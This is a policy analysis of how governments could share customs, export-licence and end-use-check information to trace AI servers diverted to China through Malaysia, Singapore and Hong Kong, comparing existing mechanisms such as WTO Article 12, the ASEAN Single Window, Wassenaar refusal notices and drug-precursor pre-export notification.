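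Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have a regional customs agreement that covers imports, exports and goods in transit. They promise only to "endeavour", in ASEAN's words, to give each other their utmost cooperation. Singapore's customs service could use the agreement to ask Malaysia where the 917 servers went, and Malaysia would have to try to help.

A government without a customs agreement can get one fairly quickly once both sides have settled the text. The UK Government's *Agreement* with Vietnam on customs cooperation (2026) took effect about eight months after the two countries signed it.

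### Article 12 of the WTO agreement

Countries without a CMAA can instead use the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017. Taiwan, Hong Kong, mainland China and the Southeast Asian countries on the route are WTO members. Article 12, reproduced in the WTO's *Measure 12*, obliges customs services to share the documents supporting a suspicious declaration, subject to many conditions.

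Before writing to another country about a particular import or export declaration, a customs officer must have reasonable grounds to doubt it, and must have checked it and inspected the available documents. The other country's customs service then looks up the matching declaration and provides its details. If asked, it also provides the invoice, packing list, certificate of origin and bill of lading that the trader filed. It should reply within 90 days "to the extent possible".

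The packing list could be very useful for tracing chips, since some exporters include serial numbers on it. But the other customs service only has to hand over papers that the trader filed with the declaration. It doesn't have to investigate, translate the documents or check that they are accurate. The list of documents includes a bill of lading, which is normally used for sea freight, but not an air waybill. An official doing the minimum could therefore leave out the air waybill, though a helpful one would send it anyway.

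| | US–Philippines customs agreement | WTO Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| What an officer can ask for | Documents, inspections, interviews, surveillance and help with seizures | Details of a declaration and certain documents filed with it |
| What the officer needs first | A reason connected with a customs offence | A particular declaration, already checked and still in doubt |
| Time limit | None | 90 days, to the extent possible |
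| Urgent requests | By telephone, then confirmed in writing | No special procedure |
| Spontaneous alerts | Yes | No |
| Use in court | Yes | Only with written permission if the other country demands an assurance |
| Grounds for refusal | Sovereignty, security, public policy, other national interests or domestic law | Public interest, domestic law, an open investigation, a trader's missing consent or harm to legitimate commercial interests, among others |

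If a country's law requires the trader's consent to share information, a smuggler could block an answer by refusing. An officer who receives documents also needs the supplying country's written agreement to pass them to any agency other than the customs authorities dealing with the matter.

Article 12 also requires the requesting country to have a declaration of its own to verify, which rules out many American requests. The United States has none for servers that went from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to Hong Kong. Taiwan could ask Malaysia about the first flight, and Malaysia could ask Hong Kong about the second, but each would first have to doubt the declaration it held. If a reply took 90 days, the servers would probably be running in China by then.

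### Automatic exchange

Article 12 allows governments to set up faster arrangements, including automatic exchange before goods arrive. Several have done so, mostly to improve statistics or save lawful traders time.

The United States and Canada have exchanged import records since January 1990. Each country uses the other's import data to work out its own exports, because customs services check imports more carefully than exports. The two countries exchange the records monthly, after the goods have arrived, and the records covered about $760 billion of goods in 2024. The exchange is meant for compiling statistics on product codes, quantities and values, not for helping investigators find out which company has a particular server.

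Under the data exchange between the United States and Canada, a company that sends goods from the United States to stay in Canada generally doesn't have to report the shipment to the Automated Export System unless the goods need a licence. If an AI server needs no licence for Canada, there is no American filing, and an investigator has to start with the Canadian import declaration. Governments that copied this system for chips would need to keep requiring both export and import declarations so that investigators could compare two independent records.

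The ASEAN Single Window connects the national systems through which traders in Southeast Asia submit their paperwork. It began in 2018 with electronic certificates of origin, which spared traders from sending paper copies by courier, according to a Singapore contribution to WCO News' *Dossier*. These certificates are of little use for tracing AI servers because traders want them to reduce import duties, and most countries in the region already charge no duty on servers under a WTO agreement on information technology.

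The ASEAN Customs Declaration Document, which members began exchanging around the end of 2020, is more promising. It contains information from the export declaration, such as the parties, tariff code, description of the goods and quantity. The importing country can use this information to decide what to inspect. However, the exporting country doesn't send the document until it has cleared the goods. A lorry can get from Singapore to Johor in under an hour, so even a short delay would mean the document arrived after the servers it describes.

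The information also goes only from the exporting country to the importing one. If Singapore sent Malaysia a declaration for each of the 917 servers, Malaysia would learn who was supposed to receive them, but Singapore wouldn't find out where they went next. The Single Window doesn't include Taiwan, Hong Kong or mainland China, so it covers neither flight on the route from Taiwan through Malaysia to Hong Kong.

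Customs offices in the EU and neighbours including Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom use the New Computerised Transit System to confirm to each other that goods have arrived. Suppose a lorry takes servers from Rotterdam to Istanbul under this procedure. When the Dutch customs office releases the lorry, it sends the Turkish office the goods description, weight, number of packages, seal numbers and deadline for arrival. The Turkish office confirms when the lorry arrives and reports whether anything is missing. If the deadline passes without a confirmation, the Dutch office starts looking for the goods.

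The trader also has to provide a financial guarantee, which covers the duties and taxes due if the goods disappear. For chips, the guarantee would have to be much larger, because a smuggler who can resell a server in China at a high markup would treat a small one as a business expense.

ASEAN has its own transit system for goods moving by road. It lets member states track the status and movement of goods, according to Singapore Customs' *Our International Participation*. This could help trace servers that travel legally through Malaysia to Thailand. It doesn't help when a company declares that servers will stay in Malaysia and later sells them, because the transit procedure either ended when the servers arrived or never applied.

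Since 2006, a pilot called Smart and Secure Trade Lanes has also let customs services in China and several EU countries tell each other about containers before they arrive. Hong Kong joined later. The pilot rewards trusted companies with fewer inspections, so a smuggler would have little reason to take part.

| Exchange | Participants | Main fields | When sent | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Canada import data | Two countries | Product code, quantity, value, origin, mode of transport | Monthly, after arrival | About $760 billion of goods in 2024 |
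| ASEAN Customs Declaration Document | Most ASEAN members | Parties, tariff code, description, quantity | After export clearance | No public count of declarations seems to exist |
| EU common transit | EU states and neighbouring countries | Parties, description, weight, packages, seals | At departure, with confirmation on arrival | Millions of movements a year |
| Smart and Secure Trade Lanes | Several EU states, China and Hong Kong | Container details, seals, results of inspections | Before arrival | Small, because it covers only selected trade lanes |

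The United States could build on talks it has already started. It signed a letter of intent with Singapore to explore linking the two countries' trade windows, according to *USA & Singapore – Letter of Intent to Explore Single Window Connectivity*. It also signed a trade deal with Malaysia on 26 October 2025, published by Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry as *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*. Malaysia agreed to align with American export controls through its own regulatory process, support electronic processing of goods before they arrive, and enter a further agreement to cooperate against duty evasion.

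None of those three commitments requires Malaysia to send the United States its export declarations. The planned duty evasion agreement concerns goods that enter the country under a false origin, which is almost the reverse of chip diversion. Still, if officials set up a secure link to exchange declarations for solar panels, they could fairly easily use it to exchange declarations for servers too.

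### Matching the records

Suppose Taiwan, Malaysia and Hong Kong pool their declarations for one quarter. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that Malaysia starts with no AI servers and gets them only from Taiwan.

| Record | Servers |
|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports to Malaysia | 1,000 |
| Malaysia's imports from Taiwan | 960 |
| Servers still on their way when the quarter ended | 30 |
| Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong | 150 |
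| Hong Kong's imports from Malaysia | 220 |
| Servers that inspectors count in Malaysian data centres and warehouses | 700 |

Taiwan recorded 40 more servers leaving for Malaysia than Malaysia recorded arriving. Thirty were still in transit, which leaves 10 unexplained. Malaysia declared 960 arrivals and 150 departures, so 810 servers should still be there. Inspectors can find only 700, so 110 are missing. Hong Kong recorded 70 more arrivals from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded departures, which probably accounts for 70 of the 110. The other 40 might have left under a false description, gone to another country, or stayed in a warehouse that nobody inspected.

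The comparison gives investigators 70 arrivals in Hong Kong to look into, along with the companies that declared them. It doesn't prove that anyone smuggled those servers. Investigators would still need the papers for each shipment to find out who sold the servers and whether the sale needed a licence.

Malaysia can do part of this work without any foreign data. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that, in November 2026, the country's deputy trade minister said the authorities would review whether chips brought into or routed through Malaysia had been re-exported. Malaysia's import and export declarations would give it the equivalent of the 810 in the example, and inspectors would then have to count the chips actually there.

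The first difficulty with real records is the tariff code. Countries share only the first six digits, which usually put an AI server in the same category as an ordinary server that costs a twentieth as much. Graphics cards shipped separately can be classified as computer parts. Each country can add its own digits, so Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore could create a code for AI servers, but they would have to define it identically. Otherwise a server could count as an AI server when it left Taiwan and as an ordinary one when it reached Malaysia.

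Comparing values instead of quantities causes a different error. Countries usually include international freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports. Suppose each server in the example costs $300,000, and freight and insurance add 2%. Taiwan would record $300 million of exports and Malaysia about $293.8 million of imports. The $6.2 million difference would suggest that about 21 servers are missing, when 40 are. Exchange rates and false prices distort the comparison further.

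Free zones are a larger gap because goods in them are inside the country but often outside its ordinary customs procedures. Goods that pass through a country also generally don't appear in its trade statistics. The 30 servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport in October were in a free trade zone on their way between two other countries, so even with honest paperwork they might not have appeared in Malaysia's import or export statistics. Investigators would have to add transit declarations and airline cargo records to the comparison.

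Timing is easier to deal with because most AI servers travel by air and arrive within a day or two. But official statistics usually come out weeks after the month they cover, so they can reveal a suspicious company or route but come too late to stop a flight. To do that, an officer needs the individual declaration before take-off.

False descriptions are harder to detect by comparing export and import declarations. If the exporter in Malaysia declares "computer components" and the importer in Hong Kong declares servers, the mismatch gives investigators a lead. But if both companies declare "computer components", the records match, and only the count inside Malaysia would show that servers had disappeared. Comparing declarations therefore works best against smugglers who don't coordinate their lies, and a syndicate that controls the companies at both ends can easily coordinate them.

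Weight might help expose such a syndicate. An eight-GPU server weighs roughly 130 kilograms and comes in a bulky crate. Airlines weigh cargo for safety and pricing, so the weight on the air waybill is probably harder to falsify than the description. A computer could flag heavy crates of "components" sent by companies that had recently imported servers, though customs officers would still open many harmless crates.

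Matching is also better at detecting one large fraud than many small ones. The 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS found in individual trade records averaged $268,000, about the price of one eight-GPU server. In March 2025 alone, Taiwan exported computer systems worth roughly 7,000 times that amount to Malaysia, so comparing national totals could not reveal a shipment of that size.

### Trade Transparency Units

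The United States has compared individual trade records with other countries since the mid-2000s. Its Trade Transparency Units, which ICE runs with foreign customs services, look mainly for money laundering through trade. A launderer might move money abroad by paying $1 million for goods worth $100,000. Comparing the two countries' declarations often exposes the scheme, because the exporter and importer report different prices.

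ICE analysts use software to compare both countries' declarations for differences in price, quantity, weight or description. They can also compare the declarations with financial records before passing promising cases to investigators. More than a dozen countries have joined, most of them in Latin America. In June 2013, ICE also signed a letter of intent for a unit in Manila to detect laundering and commercial fraud, according to its announcement, *HSI, Philippine Bureau of Customs sign agreement to establish trade transparency unit* (2013).

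In one large case in 2006, American and Brazilian investigators broke up a scheme in which companies understated the value of American exports to Brazil. The investigators estimated that the companies had evaded more than $200 million in Brazilian duties over five years, and Brazilian police carried out searches and arrests across the country. The case shows that two customs services can get results by pooling their records that neither would easily have got alone.

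The programme as a whole is harder to assess. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the units had contributed to some investigations, but that information sharing had lapsed with some partners, partners had different priorities from ICE, and the computer system had limitations. ICE had no strategy for making the units more effective and no way to measure their results, so after some 15 years nobody could say how many cases came from matched records that investigators would otherwise have missed.

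The priorities would probably differ more over chips. Brazil wanted to recover unpaid duties, which gave its customs service a strong reason to cooperate. Malaysia loses no duty when a company resells a server to China, and its data centre industry, which depends on Nvidia's chips, may not welcome more inspections. But Malaysia has an interest in keeping its access to those chips, which the United States could cut off.

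The units would also need a new design. They normally compare trade between the United States and one partner, but many diverted servers go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. A unit in Kuala Lumpur would have to match Malaysian records with Taiwanese ones, and ideally with records from Hong Kong. ICE could provide the software and analysts, but American declarations would often be irrelevant.

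### Whether Washington can name the importers

US confidentiality rules affect both automatic exchange and Malaysia's request for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips. The US government can probably share the names it has, but the rules are stricter for export filings than for licence applications.

A federal statute, 13 U.S.C. 301(g), protects export filings from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that keeping them secret would be against the national interest. The Census Bureau's regulation, 15 CFR 30.60, is stricter. It lets officials use filings for export control and other official purposes within the US government, but they can normally disclose a filing outside the government only to the companies that supplied the information. It classifies any use by a foreign government as "nonofficial".

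The Secretary can still release filings in the national interest, with limits on who sees them. But the regulation presumes that releasing them for nonofficial purposes is against the national interest, so the Secretary would need a good reason to help Malaysia. The presumption is sensible for ordinary trade because a filing reveals an American company's customers and prices, and a foreign government may own one of its competitors.

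There is a strong case for an exception here. Malaysia wants the names so it can enforce US controls, and the United States asked it to monitor these shipments. The Secretary could leave out prices, restrict the list to Malaysian customs and the trade ministry, and forbid them to pass it on. An automatic exchange would need an exception for every future filing, which would be harder to justify than an exception for a single list.

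Under 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), part of the Export Control Reform Act, BIS may not publicly release licence applications, licences, reports that companies must make to it, or information from investigations unless the Secretary finds that doing so is in the national interest. Giving names to Malaysian customs in confidence is arguably not a public disclosure, so BIS may be able to do it without a formal finding. A cautious lawyer would probably ask for one anyway, because another federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal business secrets without legal authority.

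The same provision protects information that BIS obtains under international agreements. BIS can therefore promise Malaysia that journalists and competitors can't get Malaysian customs records through an American freedom of information request. That should make it easier for Malaysia to share records in return.

The US government can't use the legal exceptions to share names it never collected, such as those of most companies that bought servers from Taiwan before the November licensing rule. If BIS used its reporting or investigative powers to get customer lists for those sales from Nvidia, the server builders and the distributors, the licence data rules would apply to those lists too.

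Malaysia could meanwhile make a rough list of AI server imports from its own import declarations. AI servers cost much more than ordinary ones, so customs officers could sort server imports by value per unit or per kilogram and start with the most expensive. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into the region between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports that C4ADS cites, and an importer of that size should be easy to spot. Small front companies and falsely described shipments would be much harder to find.

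## Channels between export control agencies

A customs declaration shows that a server crossed a border, but usually not whether the seller needed a licence or whether another country had already refused the buyer one. Export control agencies have that information and exchange some of it through formal arrangements. BIS also sends officers to check whether buyers abroad still have the goods. Most countries on the smuggling route are outside the formal arrangements, so BIS has to negotiate with each separately.

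### Notices of refused licences

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates the export controls of 42 countries on weapons and dual-use goods. Its members tell each other about licences they refuse, so that a buyer refused by one member can't quietly get the same goods from another. If Japan refuses to let a company sell a sensitive computer to a trading firm in Dubai, it should notify the other members within 60 days, and preferably within 30. For less sensitive dual-use goods, members report refusals only in aggregate, twice a year.

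South Korea can still approve the same sale. If it does within three years of Japan's refusal, it has to tell the other members, again within 60 days, but it doesn't have to consult Japan first. Japan might not hear about the sale until after the computer has arrived. The European Union is stricter with its own members. A member state has to consult the one that refused before approving an essentially identical sale, and the state that refused normally has ten working days to reply.

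These notices currently do little to help trace diverted AI chips. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and mainland China are outside the arrangement. Singapore bases much of its control list on Wassenaar's but doesn't receive the notices. The American definition of a restricted AI chip isn't on the Wassenaar list, and adding it would need the consent of every member, including Russia.

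Licence refusals could become more useful now that BIS requires licences for five more countries. If BIS turns down a reseller in Johor, the same people may register a company in Vietnam, which is not one of the five. BIS could give Vietnamese customs a good lead by sending them the directors' names and the quantity they wanted. It could do this under a bilateral agreement, subject to the confidentiality rules for licence applications, without waiting for Wassenaar to change.

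### Visits by American officers

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. An analyst in the United States picks a shipment from export and licensing records and notifies the foreign company, its government or both. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy, then visits the company, looks for the goods and compares them with the paperwork. The officer recommends one of three ratings: favourable, unfavourable if there are signs of a violation, or unverified if the officer couldn't complete the check.

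The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. There were 11 such officers as of 2025, according to a bill summary on congress.wiki, so each averaged about 150 checks over the year, or three a week.

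The best public evidence on results is the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers 676 checks aimed mainly at stopping diversion to Russia and Belarus.

| Financial year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
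| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

BIS told the auditors that almost 20% of these checks had a result other than favourable, and that this showed the checks worked. But officers found signs of a violation in fewer than 6% of all the checks, and couldn't finish the rest of the 20%. An unfinished check can still be informative. In one case, the supposed final recipient had no premises in Hong Kong and didn't answer BIS's request.

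BIS often failed to act on such results. The auditors found that it had promptly added only 26 of the 94 unverified buyers to its internal watch list, which flags licence applicants for closer screening. It added one after 706 days and left 15 off. Specialists also searched millions of shipping records by hand. One looked for transactions about a year old, while another went back up to five years. The Gigabyte rack turned up in Shanghai about a year after it shipped to Malaysia, so a visit that late might only have confirmed that it was gone.

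The auditors also objected that BIS checks less than 1% of exported items. BIS replied that most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk, which is a fair answer. A better measure for chips would be the share of large AI server shipments that an officer visits within a month or two. BIS does not appear to publish that figure.

The chance that an on-site check finds diverted chips is probably low in Southeast Asia. CNAS reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered the whole region and Australia. Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects, though some are still under construction, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Visiting each one once a year would take about four-fifths of an average officer's time. The visits would also miss warehouses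 and small resellers, and smugglers can prepare for an announced visit, as prosecutors allege they did with dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

An American officer has no power to enter a building in Malaysia, so a visit depends on the company's consent and usually on the government's cooperation. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to export to that company. If the government still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Exporters then need a licence to send it most or all American goods, and will probably not get one.

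This policy seems to have worked even in China. Chinese officials allowed more checks after the policy began, and in December 2022 BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List after successful visits. At about the same time, BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because it couldn't check them. Fear of losing American supplies can persuade a government to allow visits, at least when its companies want those supplies. But a wait of 60 or 120 days gives a smuggler enough time to move a server.

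### The Export Enforcement Five and the controls on Russia

In June 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed, as the Export Enforcement Five, to exchange information on export control violations, including trends in how smugglers buy goods. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that they also planned joint investigations and coordinated penalties. The five already shared intelligence closely, which made an agreement easier. But none of them is a usual transit state for AI chips, so although they can exchange the names of shell companies and brokers, they can't supply documents such as a Malaysian export declaration.

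The closest precedent for tracing chips through transit states is a larger coalition's effort to keep Western electronics out of Russian weapons. In July 2023 BIS, the EU, Japan and the UK listed 38 types of goods that Russia especially wanted for its weapons. By February 2024 the list had grown to 50, including integrated circuits, radio equipment and bearings. Each entry has a six-digit customs code, so officials anywhere can search their trade records for the same goods.

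The partners used those codes to look for sudden changes in trade. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European exports of many restricted goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose far above earlier levels. American and European envoys showed the figures to the three countries' governments and asked them to stop re-exports to Russia. Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned goods to Russia in March 2023, and Kazakhstan began electronically tracking goods across its territory a month later.

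Pressure on banks had a clearer effect. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Turkey's exports to Russia were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. China's exports of the high-priority goods to Russia fell from more than $600 million in December 2023 to about $300 million a month the following spring, according to Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

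The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia still imported about $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions. Much of the trade had moved to other routes, and Sher estimates that China supplied about 90% of these goods in 2023. Some were Chinese products, while others were Western components resold through China or Hong Kong.

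However, the small fall in value understates the effect of the controls, because Russia was paying more for each item. Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, found that Chinese exporters' prices for high-priority goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers. The controls therefore mainly made these goods more expensive for Russia, rather than cutting off the supply. If controls on AI chips had a similar result, Chinese companies would get fewer servers for their money but could still build large data centres.

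One case under the Russia controls involved AI servers. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent 1,111 Dell servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August that year. The servers had apparently come from Malaysia, according to trade records. Although the shipments were large and the exporter was unusual, they became public through journalists' analysis of commercial trade data.

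Parts of this approach would apply to China. With a common customs code for AI servers, the United States, Taiwan and the transit states could look for companies whose imports or exports suddenly jump. But a jump would be weaker evidence than it was in Kyrgyzstan, because Malaysia is building a large data centre industry and has good reason to import thousands of servers. It also exports ordinary servers to China legally.

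Arrivals would also be harder to see. Investigators could buy Russian customs records that named importers and products, but comparable Chinese records are much scarcer. The Russia coalition also included most of the main suppliers of the restricted goods, and its members had agreed on what to restrict. The United States has much less agreement from other countries on AI chips, but it has the advantage that nearly all the smuggled hardware contains chips from one American company.

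### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia introduced its permit requirement for American AI chips in July 2025 under the Strategic Trade Act, its export control law. The law also has a catch-all provision for goods that aren't on Malaysia's control list. A company that knows or reasonably suspects that somebody will misuse such goods must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

Smugglers are unlikely to give a month's notice, which would be more than enough time for Malaysia to ask BIS or the server builder about a buyer. Those behind the servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport described their cargo as components. The permit requirement is more useful for letting customs officers seize a server because it has no Malaysian permit, without first working out whether its sale broke American law.

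Malaysia coordinates enforcement through a multi-agency committee, which could also help foreign investigators. The trade ministry, customs service and police each hold different records, so a single contact who could pass questions to the right office would save BIS from guessing which one to ask.

*Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't make data centres disclose who uses them. The export permits would be much more informative if companies had to report each import, with serial numbers, because officials could then check whether a company was exporting chips it had promised to install.

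Malaysia's prime minister said on 13 November 2026 that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about Megaspeed's chips. Singapore's home affairs ministry had said the day before that it had sought information from destination countries as well as the United States. Both statements could be true if Singapore asked informally, or about the other companies in its investigation. But if the two governments can't agree in public on whether one asked the other for help, they need a better way to record requests. A shared log with a reference number for each request and the date of each reply would be a simple one.

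### What Singapore and Washington have agreed

Singapore's prime minister said on 24 November 2026 that the country was working with Washington on information sharing and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to Wong (2026) in the Straits Times article *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. A week earlier, he had offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore. Singapore had already done this for the BIS check at Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Tham (2026) in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

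| Feature of the mechanism | What officials had said by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To let the United States enforce its own controls |
| Visits | Singapore can facilitate American checks on companies |
| Information | The two governments will share it, but they have not said which records |
| Deadlines for replies | Nothing public |
| Use in court or for blacklisting | Nothing public |
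| American duties to share with Singapore | Nothing public |
| Start date and written text | Nothing public |

The mechanism is therefore still mostly a statement of intent, but its wording lets Singapore help without enforcing American law itself. *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, confirms that the country's customs service already helps foreign investigators as far as local law permits.

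Singapore's government does expect companies to take other countries' export controls into account, and it issued an advisory on them that the trade publication WorldECR (2025) described as an unprecedented warning. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that the prime minister went further and promised that Singapore would ensure businesses complied with other countries' export controls. It is hard to see how Singapore could do that without enforcing those controls in some form, so the written text of the mechanism will be important.

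An American inspector could visit every data centre in Singapore and see less than a twentieth of the Nvidia hardware sold to companies there. Tham reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only about 1% of its chips were used there. Most of the other chips that companies in Singapore paid for went straight from the factory to other countries.

Singapore's company and payment records are more valuable for tracing than visits. They could show who placed an order, who owned the buyer and where the buyer told its supplier to send the servers. If the mechanism covers only visits, it will miss most of what Singapore can contribute. Also giving BIS prompt access to sales records could let investigators follow servers that never entered Singapore.

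### What each government wants

American officials want leads, access to buildings and, increasingly, information about a data centre's customers. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, told reporters on 1 December that "knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question", because the US government also needs to know who uses it from abroad. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him praising Singapore's cooperation and promising that trustworthy companies would keep their access to American technology.

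Singapore complains that information mostly flows one way. In April 2026, almost three weeks after the indictment over Super Micro's servers, its home affairs minister said the United States had not approached the government with information about any Singapore companies or people involved (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026).

American prosecutors may have needed secrecy before the arrests, but the United States also benefits from sharing information with Singapore. Singapore can do more about a dishonest company if it knows what the company is accused of, and its police are more likely to help with a case if the Americans helped with an earlier one.

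Malaysia has more money at stake. Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Helping the United States protects Malaysia's supply of American chips for its data centres, but may drive away the Chinese customers who, for now, pay for many of them.

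A Malaysian official who passes a company's name to BIS on thin evidence could cause serious damage, even if the lead turns out to be wrong. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had paused about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres, and one said that nobody would lend to a company under American investigation. Malaysia therefore has good reason to insist that BIS keep early leads confidential and notify Malaysian officials before blacklisting a company on the basis of Malaysian records.

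Malaysia and Singapore also have reason to resent how the November rule treats their companies. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a two-tier market in which local operators need licences while American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. The rule gives the American companies a commercial advantage, which makes it easier for critics in the region to portray cooperation as help for foreign competitors, although Washington can argue that it has more control over American companies.

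China objects to the controls altogether and warned of retaliation over the November rule. Its laws could also penalise those who comply. In May 2025 its commerce ministry said anyone who helped implement American restrictions on Huawei's AI chips might be breaking China's anti-sanctions law. Later that year, the ministry expressed "grave concerns" about Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States, which includes commitments on export controls. China is the largest trading partner of both Malaysia and Singapore, so neither can ignore such warnings.

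It is less clear how far China would go to punish a government for stopping smuggled servers. China doesn't appear to have publicly penalised Malaysia for its permit rule or the airport seizures. Beijing is also trying to reduce Chinese companies' dependence on American chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that it has approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips. China might react more strongly if Malaysia gave BIS lists of Chinese cloud customers, since that would affect far more companies than a few airport seizures.

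### What could buy cooperation

Faster licences are probably the best thing Washington can offer. BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025, before it had to handle chip exports to five more countries. A two-month wait is expensive for a data centre that has already paid for land and power. BIS could promise an answer in, say, 20 days to buyers in countries that send it export declarations for AI servers. It could also extend the exemption for American cloud companies to local operators that accept inspections and report their inventories.

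The United States has made similar bargains in the Gulf. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that its agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia let them invest in advanced American chips under strong security conditions. In July 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it was easing export controls for the UAE, according to a BIS notice. Singapore and Malaysia can cite this as evidence that security commitments should earn them better access. But the Gulf agreements mainly concern a few very large buyers, whereas tracing in Southeast Asia has to cover many small resellers.

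BIS can also write conditions into licences. A licence could require the buyer to admit inspectors at short notice, keep a list of serial numbers and report any resale. Tang and Tran write that BIS already requires licensees selling Nvidia's H200 to China to identify downstream users and restrict resale, but they doubt that BIS can verify compliance there. It has a better chance in Malaysia or Singapore if the host government allows visits. These conditions bind the company because it agreed to them, so Malaysia wouldn't have to enforce American law, but they don't bind a second buyer who never applied for a licence.

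Market access is a stronger incentive, but a riskier one. BIS says the Trump administration's reciprocal trade agreements require partners to align with American controls and coordinate on enforcement. The November rule adds the threat of import restrictions. This pressure may persuade a government to pass a law or make a few prominent seizures, but it is less likely to make a customs officer answer a routine question quickly. A government that expects to be punished for every diverted server also has a reason not to look for diverted servers.

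More staff would help with the routine questions. BIS has requested $450 million for the 2027 financial year, nearly double its previous budget, and wants to add 290 enforcement agents and expand its work overseas, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. The bill summarised on congress.wiki would place at least 20 export control officers abroad, up from 11. If the nine extra officers worked at the current pace, they could do about 1,300 more checks a year. Posting a few of them in Kuala Lumpur to work alongside Malaysian customs could greatly help chip tracing.

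Washington could pay for staff on the Malaysian side as well. An American officer can ask for an export declaration, but a Malaysian official has to find it, check whether the law allows its release and send it. A small team of analysts and better software in Kuala Lumpur would cost very little compared with the billions of dollars' worth of servers passing through the region. Malaysia could also use the team to enforce its own permit rule, which would make the arrangement easier to defend to the Malaysian public.

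Singapore may value reciprocity more than money. The United States could promise to acknowledge each request within a few days, name an official responsible for it and give a date for the next update. It could also tell Singapore when a company there comes under investigation, unless a senior prosecutor certifies that this would endanger the case. Under such a rule, American prosecutors could still have kept the Super Micro investigation secret, but they would have had to review that decision after the arrests in March 2026.

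## Tracing systems for drug precursors and firearms

Governments already share information routinely about two other kinds of goods that criminals divert from lawful trade. Exporting countries notify importing countries before shipping drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Police trace guns from the manufacturer to the first buyer, usually within days or weeks. An agreement on AI chips could borrow from both systems, but American chip controls have far less support than drug control, which nearly every government has agreed to.

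### Notice before shipment

Most drug precursors have lawful uses, so governments check individual shipments instead of banning the trade. Pseudoephedrine, for example, is used to make both cold medicines and methamphetamine. Since 2006, governments have made these checks through PEN Online (Pre-Export Notification Online), a system run by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors how countries carry out the UN drug conventions.

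Suppose a German company wants to sell a ton of pseudoephedrine to a medicine maker in Indonesia. The German company applies for an export authorisation and names the buyer, the final recipient, the quantity and the planned route. German officials enter the shipment in PEN Online, where Indonesian officials can see it. The Indonesian officials check whether the buyer exists, has an import permit and plausibly needs a ton. If something looks wrong, they object through the system, and the German officials hold the shipment while they investigate.

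The legal basis for notifying countries of precursor shipments is Article 12 of the United Nations (1988) convention against drug trafficking. Before a shipment leaves, the exporting country must supply the names and addresses of the exporter and importer, the chemical, the quantity, the expected point of entry and the dispatch date. It owes this information only to countries that have formally asked for it, and it can require them to keep trade secrets confidential. The convention gives the importing country no explicit veto, so the exporting country decides how to respond to an objection.

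The convention sets no deadline for a reply, but exporting countries can set their own. Under the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 111/2005* (2005), the importing country has 15 working days to respond. If it sends no warning by then, the exporting member state may allow the shipment. The European Commission has proposed replacing this regulation (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament*, 2025).

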